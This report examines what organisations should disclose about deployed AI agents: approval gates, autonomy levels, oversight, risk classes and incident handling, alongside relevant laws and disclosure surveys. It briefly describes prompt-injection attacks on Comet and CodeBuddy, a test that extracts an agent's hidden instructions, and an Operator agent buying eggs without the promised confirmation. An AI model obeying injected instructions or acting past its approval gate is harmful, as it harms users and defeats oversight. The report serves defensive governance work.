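# Minimum Safety Disclosures for Deployed AI Agents

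## What a safety disclosure for an AI agent contains

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to take actions towards a goal with limited step-by-step instruction. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text for a person to decide what to do with, an agent can itself send an email, change a customer record or pay a bill. A safety disclosure is an organisation's account of how its agent behaves where it could do harm: what it declines to do, when it hands a decision to a person, who monitors it, how serious its mistakes could be, and what the organisation does after a serious mistake.

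There is no settled definition of an agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists common features instead. Agents plan, decide and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, describes degrees of agenticness, which increase as a system has harder goals, works in more complex surroundings, adapts better to the unexpected and needs less supervision.

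An agent's list of parts matters more for disclosure than its definition. IMDA lists eight parts: the model, its instructions, memory, planning, tools, the protocols that connect it to tools and other agents, controls such as access limits and human approvals, and logging. A document about the model covers only one of these, or two if it also covers planning.

### Why a document about the model is not enough

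Suppose a company wants an agent to handle a supplier's $4,000 invoice. If the agent has read-only access to the accounts, it can find the invoice and draft a payment, which a clerk then makes. If the agent has bank access with an approval gate (a step it cannot pass until a human agrees), it prepares the payment and waits. If the gate applies only above $5,000, the agent pays the invoice without human review. The model and everything its developer has published about it are the same in all three cases.

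An agent without delete permission cannot delete a file, whatever the model attempts, while an agent that has the permission but is instructed not to use it probably won't. IMDA advises organisations to prefer technical limits, such as withheld permissions, and to add monitoring or human review where they have only instructions.

The same guidance separates an agent's action-space from its autonomy, which people often confuse. Action-space is the range of things the agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how far the agent decides for itself, which depends on its instructions and on how much humans take part. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives the example of an agent that runs all day in the background without supervision but can call only a calculator, so it has plenty of autonomy but very little power to do damage.

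*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues), which surveys what developers publish about 30 prominent agents, warns that regulators and buyers risk "false assurance from model-only documentation". This is because the behaviour that matters for safety comes from planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's capabilities.

### Developers and deployers

The developer is the organisation that builds the model or the agent product. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent for its own tasks or to serve its customers. A company that builds an agent for its own use is both. These terms can have different meanings in older documents. Shavit and colleagues, for example, use "system deployer" for both the party that builds the agent and the party that runs it.

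One agent can involve three firms. HubSpot, which sells customer-management software, offers Breeze, a tool businesses use to set up their own agents from templates. Breeze supports only OpenAI's models, so OpenAI supplies the model, HubSpot supplies the agent builder, and the business customer deploys the agent. According to Staufer and colleagues, the customer chooses during set-up whether the agent's actions need approval. Approval is the default, but agents that start automatically, for instance when data changes, can run in the background without it.

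OpenAI can state what it trained the model to refuse, and HubSpot can state which approval settings exist and what their defaults are. Only the customer knows whether someone has turned approval off and who receives the approval requests. Disclosure is easier for ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, because OpenAI controls both the model and the software around it, whereas most chat agents depend on another company's model.

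Shavit and colleagues use a hypothetical example to show how several parties can blame one another for an agent's mistake. A user outside Japan asks an agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and it buys a plane ticket to Japan, which the user notices too late for a refund. The model developer could have made the system more reliable, the deployer could have blocked purchases without approval, the user could have denied the agent the ability to make purchases, and the airline could have required a human's consent.

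A disclosure can record who controlled each setting, though it doesn't settle who pays. The deployer is best placed to compile it because only the deployer sees the final configuration. IMDA holds deployers accountable for what their agents do and advises them to require their suppliers to disclose information about capabilities and data handling.

### Autonomy levels, L1 to L5

Feng and colleagues sort agents by what the user still does. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) adopts their scale and traces the long history of such scales back to a ten-level one for operating undersea equipment remotely.

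| Level | User's role | Who does the work | What the user can do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and directs; the agent helps on request | Control every step |
| L2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the plan, or take over the agent's work at any time |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for expertise and preferences | Pause it, comment and request changes |
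| L4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets a blocker or a consequential action | Approve, reject or supply a missing password |
| L5 | Observer | The agent does everything | Read the logs, or use an emergency off-switch |

On this scale, an agent that drafts a payment when a clerk requests it is at L1. One that needs approval only for payments above $5,000 is at L4, and one that never needs approval is at L5. The level is a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent that has to consult its user before every action still has low autonomy.

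A single autonomy level rarely describes a whole product. The AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry lists three: L2 because the user can take over and hand control back, L3 because the agent can seek feedback, and L4 because in some cases it proceeds if it receives none. Breeze operates at L1 to L3 while a customer is designing an agent and at L5 once automatic triggers start that agent.

The names can also mislead. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares the Feng scale with an older one by Morris and colleagues, which names its levels after the AI's role. "Consultant" means the AI at level 2 of the Morris scale, but the user at level 3 of the Feng scale. IMDA uses four degrees of human involvement. A company that publishes only a label doesn't tell readers much, so it should spell out what the user does.

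Feng and colleagues leave open a problem specific to L4, which is how an agent can reliably recognise that an action is consequential. A dollar limit avoids this problem for payments, but emails have no equally simple measure.

Levels also go out of date. Feng and colleagues propose that an outside body test agents and issue certificates that cap the level at which each agent may run. Adding a tool that can alter a database could void the certificate, because the agent may then need approval in new situations. A disclosure that a company writes itself becomes outdated in the same way, so it needs a date and a version number.

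### From model cards to agent cards

Model cards, the oldest of the relevant document types, record fairly static facts about a model, such as its purpose, architecture and training data. System cards also cover the developer's testing, the risks and the safeguards for a model or a whole product.

Some system cards describe agents. OpenAI's *Operator System Card*, about an early browsing agent, sorts actions by how severe the harm could be and how easily someone could reverse it. Its example of an inconvenience that still calls for safeguards is buying the wrong pair of shoes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) lists the agent's tools: a remote browser, a terminal with limited network access, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. Few developers publish anything so specific, and even these cards cannot describe what a particular business has connected or switched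 off.

Agent cards are meant to fill that gap. The AI Agent Index has a card for each product it covers, with 45 fields that include approval requirements and emergency stops. Researchers fill in these cards from public information, and the deployer's own settings aren't included. *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) proposes that companies keep cards for their own agents, listing the owner, the risk assessment, the autonomy level and evidence of "least privilege", meaning that the agent can reach only the data and tools it needs.

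*Policy Cards* (2025) argues that system cards and similar documents describe how developers trained or tested a system but do not bind it to any rule in operation. It proposes machine-readable rules that a deployed agent must obey. This seems right but incomplete, because such rules control the agent, and people outside the company still need an account they can read.

### The five categories of statement

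This report selects the following five statements from several sources. No known law or standard requires exactly these five as a minimum. The sample answers are for the fictional invoice agent.

| Category | Question | Uninformative answer | Answer an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety criteria | When must the agent decline? | "It follows our responsible-use policy." | "It refuses any payment to an account that is not on the approved supplier list." |
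| Escalation and halting | When does it hand a decision to a human, and when does it stop in mid-task? | "It asks for help when unsure." | "It requests approval above $500 and halts after two failed payments." |
| Human oversight | Who approves, watches and can stop it? | "There is always a human in the loop." | "The duty accounts manager approves requests. Anyone in finance can suspend the agent." |
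| Risk class | How serious could its mistakes be, and what safeguards follow? | "We consider it low risk." | "Class 2 of 3, assessed on 3 March: moderate loss, partly reversible. Class 2 requires an approval gate." |
| Incident handling | What happens after a serious failure? | "We take incidents seriously." | "The on-call engineer suspends the agent within an hour; finance tells the supplier within a day." |

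The answers in the last column may still be false, but an auditor could check them because they contain specific details, such as a supplier list, a sum of money, a job title, a date or a deadline.

Much of the set comes from IMDA, which advises organisations to define checkpoints for human approval, audit whether that oversight still works, and weigh severity and reversibility before deployment. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) includes interruptibility and human oversight among ten principles for managing agent risk. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George et al., 2025) collects 831 measures from 13 frameworks for AI in general and sorts nearly all of them into 23 groups. It sensibly separates incident response from incident reporting, since a company can contain a failure quickly without reporting it. With so many measures to choose from,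 another compiler could reasonably add a sixth category, such as data handling or security testing.

Dayos, a Singapore company whose agent handles its internal IT requests, contributed a checkable statement to IMDA's framework. Dayos scored each type of request by severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review every step. The agent resets passwords without an engineer, subject to biweekly audits. Repairs to failed connections need an engineer's sign-off, and the agent does not touch production deployments or security changes. Anyone with the request log could test this account. Microsoft's *AI Agent Incident Classification and Response Workflow* also sets checkable response times of under an hour when an agent is causing harm and under four hours when a kill switch fails.

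The State of Oregon's *User Disclosure* (2026) offers state agencies this wording for document-processing agents: "AI can make mistakes. Please double-check all output." The notice serves its purpose of letting people know that AI had a part in the work, but it answers none of the five questions.

### Having a control, disclosing it and proving that it works

In the Operator system card, OpenAI disclosed a policy of safeguards, including explicit confirmation, for risky steps such as completing a purchase. AARP, the American association for older people, reports that a Washington Post columnist's Operator agent "went rogue and spent $31 on a dozen eggs". One purchase can't establish how often the safeguard failed, but it shows that a disclosed safeguard can fail in use.

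A company may also have a working off-switch that it has never mentioned in public. Staufer and colleagues therefore write "None found" where they found no public information and "None" only where they confirmed that a feature was absent.

*AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for grading released agents, scores the quality of a safeguard separately from the strength of the evidence for it. The weakest evidence it accepts is documentation. Stronger forms are, in ascending order, code and configuration, the developer's own test runs, and a published test suite that anyone can re-run. The strongest are trials in the assessor's own sandbox and tests by a party independent of both assessor and developer. Code ranks low because an approval step may be present in the code but switched off by a setting in production, and only running the agent will reveal this.

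The proposed standard of proof for an approval gate requires testers to reach every tool that can take a consequential action, include scenarios with planted malicious instructions, and run each scenario at least five times. The gate fails if even one action goes through without the approval or constraint the developer claims.

The grades deserve less trust than the ordering of evidence. The authors, who work at the company Algen.AI, set the grade thresholds by their own judgement and have not calibrated them. They used language models as judges, and when they changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 agents kept the same grade. A deployer can use the ordering without the grades by noting beside each of the five statements whether it rests on a policy document, a configuration file, a test log or a test by an outsider.

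## What laws and guidance ask organisations to state

Of the main laws and guidelines, only Singapore's guidance covers all five categories of statement, and most of those statements stay inside the company. The American state laws that require publication apply only to developers of the most advanced models. Many texts also require a safeguard without requiring anyone to describe it to outsiders, so the table lists who receives each statement as well as what it covers. These texts show what lawmakers and advisers want, but they don't prove that the safeguards work.

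| Text | Who it applies to | Categories it reaches | Who receives the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 2023 practices (Shavit and colleagues) | Voluntary, for developers, deployers and users | Safety criteria, escalation and halting, human oversight | Mostly the user |
| Singapore's framework (IMDA) | Voluntary, for any organisation deploying agents | All five, mostly as internal practice | Users, who get a shorter list |
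| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Developers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Human oversight, known risks | The deployer |
| EU AI Act, Articles 26 and 27 | Deployers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 | Human oversight; for some deployers also risks and incident handling | Workers, a regulator |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, mainly the largest | Risk thresholds and incident handling, for catastrophic risks | The public, the state |
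| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Much the same as SB 53 | The public, the state |

### OpenAI's practices of 2023

Shavit and colleagues proposed seven practices for developers and deployers: check that an agent suits its task; limit its actions and require approval for the riskiest; give it cautious default behaviour; let users see what it is doing; monitor it automatically; make it traceable to a responsible person; and ensure someone can always turn it off. They hoped everyone would agree on such a baseline, so that after an accident people could work out who had fallen short of it.

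Shavit and colleagues suggest that agents should be prepared for being stopped partway through a task. For example, if a user stops an agent that is arranging a meeting for five people after it has sent two invitations, it should already have a script ready to tell those two people the meeting may not happen. The user should also be able to stop any other agents that the first one has started. A disclosure that says only "You can stop the agent at any time" is therefore incomplete, because it doesn't explain what happens to unfinished work. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that deployers make agents time out periodically until a human reauthorises them. The time limit would be easy to disclose as a number of hours.

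Most of the information in this scheme goes to the user, who would get a ledger of the agent's actions. The paper presents a ledger as a lighter measure than approval, suited to actions that are easier to reverse. In high-stakes dealings, such as financial transactions, the other party could also demand an identifier that links the agent to a responsible person. The paper doesn't propose a published statement for people who only want to know how an agent behaves, and it leaves open how a deployer should tell users when an agent is reliable enough to use.

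### Singapore's framework

Singapore published the first version of its framework in January 2026 and released version 1.5 on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies. Its four dimensions are assessing and limiting risks before deployment, making humans meaningfully accountable, putting technical controls in place, and enabling users to act responsibly. The framework is guidance and is not legally binding.

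The second dimension contains the approval checkpoints. IMDA suggests requiring human approval in four situations:

- The action is high-stakes, such as editing sensitive data or making a final medical or legal decision.
- The action is irreversible. The examples are permanent deletion, payments and sending communications.
- The agent behaves unusually, for instance by choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median.
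- The action crosses a limit that the user has set, such as a maximum price.

IMDA offers the list as a set of possibilities, so companies don't have to send every email and payment to a human for approval, as the second item would require if read literally. Elsewhere, the framework describes agents that need approval only for payments above a predefined amount, but it doesn't suggest an amount. A company could set its threshold at $50 or $50,000 and claim to follow the guidance, which is a good reason to disclose the figure to someone.

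The delivery example is useful because its threshold of twice the median turns "unusual behaviour", which sounds too vague to disclose, into a rule an auditor could check. The invoice agent could have a similar rule, such as asking for approval when an invoice is more than double that supplier's usual bill.

IMDA also says the system should deny an action by default if the human supervisor is unreachable or the agent attempts a new kind of action that no approval policy covers. Low-priority alerts can wait for a scheduled review, but serious ones may require halting the agent until a person has reviewed them. How the system behaves when no supervisor responds is one of the most informative details an outsider could learn about an approval gate.

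The Chinese technology company Tencent contributed the rules for its coding agent, CodeBuddy. By default, the agent can read files without approval but needs approval to edit them or to run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). Approval for editing lasts one session, while approval for shell commands can be permanent for that project or command. "Approval required" describes both cases, so a disclosure should also state how long an approval lasts.

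Only the fourth dimension deals mainly with what to tell people. IMDA advises organisations to tell customers, at the point of contact, that they are dealing with an agent. It also advises telling them what the agent may do and decide, how it uses their data, what they should check themselves, and which human to contact if the agent malfunctions or they dispute a decision. Employees who work with agents should get the same information, plus training in how agents commonly fail.

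That list leaves out the organisation's approval thresholds, the risk assessment and the plan for handling an incident. A company could follow the whole framework and still leave its customers unable to answer most of the five questions. Dayos and Tencent disclosed more than IMDA advises telling customers. Their disclosures were voluntary, so they show only that a company can publish its approval rules in some detail, not that such disclosure is common.

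### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding, but its main duties depend on what a system is used for. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and assessing credit among the high-risk uses, and describes most AI systems as posing "limited to no risk". An agent that only pays invoices is not in the high-risk group.

The developer of a high-risk system (the "provider" in the Act) must supply instructions for use. The European Commission's *Article 13* requires these to include the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, foreseeable circumstances (including misuse) in which it could endanger people's health, safety or rights, the measures for human oversight, and how to collect and interpret its logs. For example, the developer of an agent that shortlists job applicants would have to tell the employer how accurate it is, when it might treat applicants unfairly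 and how a recruiter can supervise it.

These instructions go to the deployer, and Article 13 doesn't require anyone to publish them. It also doesn't explicitly list the tasks an agent will refuse, or the level of uncertainty at which the agent hands a decision to a person. A developer could include both under oversight measures, but could probably also leave them out.

Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, according to RGPD's *Human oversight*, which reproduces the article. The Act comes closest to setting safety criteria in a recital, which explains the law but creates no duties of its own. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, oversight measures should, where appropriate, include built-in constraints that the system cannot override.

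Deployers must also follow the instructions and, as Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* sets out, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an employer must tell affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work, though workers could be told that they will be subject to a system without being told who can overrule it. The article also requires public authorities to register the systems they use.

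Article 27 comes closest to requiring the five statements. It requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's summary, the assessment covers the intended use, the people affected, the specific risks, the human oversight measures and what the deployer will do if a risk materialises. This puts three of the five categories in one document. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and deployers that use AI to score credit or to price life and health insurance. They must send the results to a regulator but need not publish them. The EU's AI Office must produce a questionnaire template for these assessments, which could also give other deployers a useful starting point.

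None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's briefing *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement the law's most consequential change. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI built into regulated products.

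One reason for the delay is that the technical standards weren't ready. Europe's standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until the others appear, developers have little official detail on what counts as adequate instructions or oversight. A more basic rule has applied since August 2026. It requires that people be able to tell when they are dealing with an AI system but, like Oregon's notice, doesn't cover any of the five questions.

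Under the Act, a business that adapts a general-purpose agent to screen job applicants can also become the provider of a high-risk system, with the documentation duties that come with that role. The amended text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, then requires the original supplier to tell the business about known limitations and failure modes and give it technical access for testing. The supplier doesn't have this duty if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Suppliers have an incentive to include this restriction in their terms, so a deployer should check for it before relying on their help.

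### California, New York and Congress

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, covers frontier models, which it defines as those trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have the heaviest duties. Each must publish a framework that explains how it decides whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what safeguards it applies in response, and how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. When it releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a report that states the model's intended uses and any restrictions on use, and summarises its catastrophic-risk assessments.

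New York's RAISE Act will similarly require large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, register with a new state office, send it quarterly assessments of catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). The state planned to open registration in November 2026 and start enforcement in January 2027.

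Both laws may face a federal challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to contest state AI laws that conflict with his policy of minimal regulation. Congress had passed no law on frontier AI by early December 2026, although its members had proposed several. One proposal, from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would require certain developers to keep the ability to "throttle, suspend, or fully shut down a covered AI system". As Spangler describes it, the proposal requires only that this ability exist, so a deployer's customers would still not know who may use it.

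### The deployers that nobody covers

No AI-specific law described here obliges a wholesaler with 200 employees that runs the invoice agent to tell anyone when its agent declines, asks or stops. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't apply because the wholesaler has never trained a frontier model. Paying suppliers isn't on the EU's high-risk list, and Singapore's framework is voluntary. Ordinary contract and data-protection law still apply.

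The company that supplies the model may well have published a safety framework, but it will not help the wholesaler's suppliers much. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A framework written to that definition need not cover a $4,000 payment to the wrong account. The frontier laws therefore do not cover most agents, because of both who they bind and the size of the harm they address.

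There is a case for not extending a filing duty to every deployer. Deployers far outnumber frontier developers, most of their agents can do only modest damage, and regulators could not read that many filings. The EU moved in this direction when it gave smaller companies a simplified form for their technical documentation.

This is a good argument against making every deployer file with a regulator, but a weaker one against asking for the statements at all. The five sample answers for the invoice agent come to about 75 words, and a company that can't write similar ones probably doesn't know how its agent is set up.

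### Can people game a published threshold?

A company might object that publishing a threshold helps dishonest people stay under it. Suppose the invoice agent pays anything up to $500 without review. An approved supplier who knows this can collect $4,900 by sending ten false invoices for $490 each instead of a single invoice, which would have gone to the accounts manager.

The objection is correct about this rule, but secrecy would not protect it for long. The supplier can find the limit by sending invoices of different sizes and noticing which payments arrive a day late. Fixing the rule is better. If the agent needs approval once a supplier's total passes $500 in a week, the second $490 invoice goes to a human, and the supplier gains much less from knowing the limit.

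Agents can also reveal their own rules. IMDA describes a test of an internal agent at City Developments Limited, a Singapore property company. The testers gave the agent partly correct versions of its hidden instructions to see whether it would correct them or fill in the gaps. An agent that does either could reveal its approval threshold to anyone who uses this technique.

Secrecy is more useful when a safeguard works by detecting suspicious patterns. For example, a CodeBuddy user may have given standing approval to a command that fetches documentation, and an attacker could add an instruction to the end that writes a file. Tencent's system can prompt the user for approval again when an approved command looks suspicious in this way. If Tencent published the exact patterns that trigger the check, attackers could write commands that avoid them.

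American banking has long combined a public reporting threshold with confidential reports. Banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the government. Some people split their deposits to stay below that figure, so Congress made it a crime to do so. Banks must also report suspicious activity, and they may not tell the customer that they have done so. The public threshold has lasted through decades of attempts to evade it because these confidential reports help detect evasion.

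The usual reply to this objection is to give different audiences different amounts of detail, as several of the texts already do. In the EU, deployers get the instructions for use, while the fuller technical documentation is for regulators and the bodies that certify products. IMDA treats customers and employees separately. SB 53 lets developers redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety.

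Companies may be tempted to move anything embarrassing into the confidential tier. SB 53 offers a sensible partial remedy by requiring developers to describe the nature of what they redact and justify the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and to keep the full version for five years. The wholesaler could describe and justify a redaction in one sentence, such as "We have withheld the exact payment limits to prevent fraud; our auditor has them."

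That sentence is useful only if the auditor exists and has read the limits. Frontier developers can send their assessments to a state office, and some high-risk systems in Europe will have an outside certifier. The wholesaler has neither, so it would have to get its financial auditor, an insurer or a large customer to review the limits, probably by contract. Without such a reviewer, tiered disclosure would mostly give organisations an excuse to publish less.

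Whether a company discloses an approval threshold should depend on whom the threshold protects. The wholesaler's limit protects it from its suppliers, so it can reasonably keep the figure from them if it tells them that an approval gate exists, who operates it and how to dispute a payment. A shopping agent's spending limit protects the shopper, who needs to know the exact amount. IMDA advises letting users set their own approval thresholds where appropriate, which is hard to do if the company keeps the current one secret.

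## What surveys and compliance audits find organisations publish

Published information about AI agents describes their features in far more detail than their safeguards. The best evidence comes from a survey of 30 agents, an assessment of 12 developers' safety policies, and a comparison of company filings with recorded AI incidents. None of the three covered how individual businesses configure the agents they buy, so there is no comparable figure for deployers like the wholesaler with the invoice agent. The closest evidence on deployers comes from New York City, where a law requires employers to publish audits of their automated hiring tools, but few have posted any.

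### How the AI Agent Index collected its data

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, Staufer and colleagues started with 95 candidate products and kept 30: 12 chat products with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms on which businesses build their own agents. To qualify, a product had to make at least three tool calls without help, change things outside the conversation and be available to the public for general tasks. It also needed a large audience or a prominent developer. The Index therefore leaves out agents that companies build for internal use and specialised agents such as legal assistants.

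Seven of the researchers filled in the 45 fields for each agent, using public information up to 31 December 2025. Each filled in the same fields for all 30 agents, which helped keep the entries consistent, and a second person reviewed every entry. They tried demos where they could but did not test the agents' behaviour, so an entry that an agent needs approval for purchases is based on the developer's account, not on observation.

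The researchers also sent the companies drafts of their entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% responded, and only four gave substantive comments. Some "None found" entries may therefore be there because the researchers missed a page. A company could easily have corrected such an oversight, but nobody knows how many of the companies that did not respond read the draft.

Some of the counts changed during review. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, a press release from February 2026, gave 198 empty fields out of 1,350 and known security problems for five agents. The final paper gives 227 empty fields and known security problems for eight agents. Browser agents had the highest share of missing safety information in the press release, just ahead of enterprise platforms, but in the final paper enterprise platforms have the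 highest share, at 66% against 60% for browser agents. The overall disclosure gap is large in both versions, but small differences between product types don't mean much.

### What developers disclose in each category

The Index's best-known result is that 135 of 240 safety fields (eight for each of the 30 agents) are empty. This figure is only a rough guide to the five categories of statement, because the eight fields include capability benchmarks and bug bounties (rewards for reporting security flaws) but not approval requirements or stop controls, which are in a different group. This table matches the Index's results to the five categories as closely as possible.

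| Category | Closest information in the Index | Result for the 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Safety criteria | Guardrails against harmful actions | No guardrails documented for 9 |
| Escalation and halting | Approval requirements and stop controls | 20 document a way to pause or stop; 4 document none although they run autonomously |
| Human oversight | What users can see of the agent's work | 10 show detailed records of actions; 6 show only summarised reasoning |
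| Risk class | Which risks the developer evaluated | 7 have system cards covering catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse |
| Incident handling | Known incidents and ways to report flaws | 8 have known incidents or security concerns; 18 have a bug bounty or a policy for reporting flaws |

The matches for the last two categories are weak. The Index has no field for a risk class assigned before deployment, or for what a company does after a serious failure. A bug bounty lets an outsider report a flaw, but it doesn't show how quickly the company would suspend the agent.

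Approval gates differ by type of product. Three command-line coding agents ask for approval before sensitive operations such as editing files or executing commands. Four browser agents ask only at high-risk steps, such as logging in or paying. Five of the 30 products offer a "watch mode", in which the user follows critical actions live. On enterprise platforms, the business usually sets the rules while designing the agent. Once deployed, agents from six of these platforms can start when an email arrives or a database changes, and finish the task with no human involved.

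The four products with no documented way to stop them are Alibaba's MobileAgent, HubSpot's Breeze, IBM's watsonx Orchestrate and n8n, though they may have an undocumented one. For some enterprise platforms, the only documented options are to stop every agent at once or to withdraw the whole deployment. A business that wanted to halt one mistaken payment run would have to shut down its customer-service agent too, which staff may hesitate to do. A useful disclosure would list everything that each stop control shuts down.

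Evidence from testing is scarcer. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents disclose no internal safety results, and no information on third-party testing is available for 23. The AI Agent Index website identifies 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers have published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of them: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

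Even a complete entry can lack important detail. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, is the only product with information in all eight safety fields. But its entries on risks, internal evaluations, outside testing and benchmarks all point to the system card for Opus 4.5, the underlying model. That card is relevant evidence because it covers misuse of agents and includes an outside test of tool use, but it doesn't describe how Claude Code behaves with a particular set of permissions. Across the Index, a filled field averages 14 words, which is often enough to state that a safeguard exists but not to explain how it works.

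The number of agents with known incidents is hard to interpret. Most of the reported problems involve prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in a web page or other content that the agent reads. Security researchers or affected parties had already made these problems public. Popular products attract more of their attention, so an agent with a known incident may be no less safe than one with none recorded.

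For 21 of the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found no documented default for telling people they are dealing with an AI. Enterprise platforms generally leave this basic notice to the business that deploys the agent.

The 2024 and 2025 editions of the AI Agent Index don't show whether disclosure has improved. The 2024 edition covered 67 systems under broader criteria, so any difference in percentages would mostly reflect the change in which products the researchers chose. Only nine fields stayed the same in 2025. Both editions found little information about developers' safety practices.

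### ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Breeze

Developers handle disclosure differently. ChatGPT Agent is one of the best-documented agents in the Index, partly because of its system card, and it asks for approval before sensitive steps such as checkout. But Staufer and colleagues warn that users may not realise when a request will have real consequences, because the same chat window answers simple questions and takes actions on websites.

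Comet, a browser from the AI search company Perplexity, has no comparable approval gates. Once the user sends a request, the agent works on its own, and the user can't easily intervene until it finishes. The researchers found no safety evaluation of Comet, no third-party testing and no sandboxing (running an agent in an isolated environment to limit the damage it can do). Perplexity has published research on defending against prompt injection, but no safety results for Comet itself. In 2025, security researchers showed that text on a malicious web page could make Comet follow an attacker's commands.

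HubSpot's disclosures about Breeze focus on data security. The company lists privacy and security certifications and says that an outside firm, PacketLabs, tried to break into the system, but it publishes neither the method nor the results. Customers can't use data protection certificates to judge whether the agent might email the wrong person. Breeze's default approval setting is an advantage, and so is the fact that its tools mostly access the customer's own databases, which limits the harm to outsiders. But HubSpot's documents tell customers only that they can require approval, not how to halt an agent that is already running.

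This comparison ranks the agents' documentation, not their safety. Still, a buyer with only the documentation can plan around the points where ChatGPT Agent requires approval, but can't do the same for Comet.

### The safety policies of frontier developers

Half of the products in the Index refer to a safety framework. For ten products, the researchers found none. Only one of the five Chinese products had a published framework, although the other developers may have unpublished policies.

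*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. It scored each framework from 0% to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

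Stelling and colleagues call the standard aspirational, and developers could object that it is unrealistic for a young industry. But Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. Most companies could therefore promise much more without going beyond what a competitor has already put in writing.

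Several criteria resemble the five categories, but they cover a company's decisions about a model rather than an agent's behaviour during a task. One is whether the company will stop developing or deploying a model if its safeguards are inadequate. No company scored above 50%. OpenAI commits to halting development when a model reaches a critical level of capability, but doesn't say whether it would withdraw a model already in use. xAI, the developer of the Grok models, writes that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". This wording is too vague for anyone to predict when xAI would act, or to show afterwards that it should have.

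The frameworks are also vague about how well safeguards have to work. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that fewer than 1% of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) succeed. No company scored above 10% for setting such measurable targets. Many frameworks also use terms such as "meaningful uplift" for the help a model could give an attacker, without saying how much help is meaningful. The invoice agent's uninformative answer, "We consider it low risk", is vague in the same way.

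Emergency plans vary more. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored 75% because it commits to regular safety drills, while Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit, and none promised to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 scored 90% for committing to annual external audits. SaferAI, which carried out the assessment, discloses that it helped to write G42's framework, so there is reason to be cautious about G42's third place overall.

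The scores measure what companies have written and are weak evidence of what they do. xAI released its Grok 4 model without a model card, despite committing to share evaluation results. Conversely, a company with careful internal procedures but a short public document would score badly. Rankings also depend heavily on the evidence an assessor accepts. Meta scored 21% in this assessment but 5% from AI Lab Watch, a separate project that looks beyond the frameworks.

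Some companies have weakened their commitments in later revisions without clearly explaining why. A reader who sees only the current version can't tell that it has changed, so a disclosure needs a record of changes as well as a date. The assessment is itself partly out of date, because it covers Anthropic's policy of May 2025, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### What companies tell investors

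Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents, and companies can usually choose what to put in them. But US securities law requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe any risk that a reasonable investor would consider important. They may be liable if what they write is misleading.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether these filings had named the kinds of harm that AI systems later caused. They collected 9,001 AI incidents from public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company that supplied or used the system had filed reports both before and after the incident. They used language models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and the results closely matched a human coder's on samples of each.

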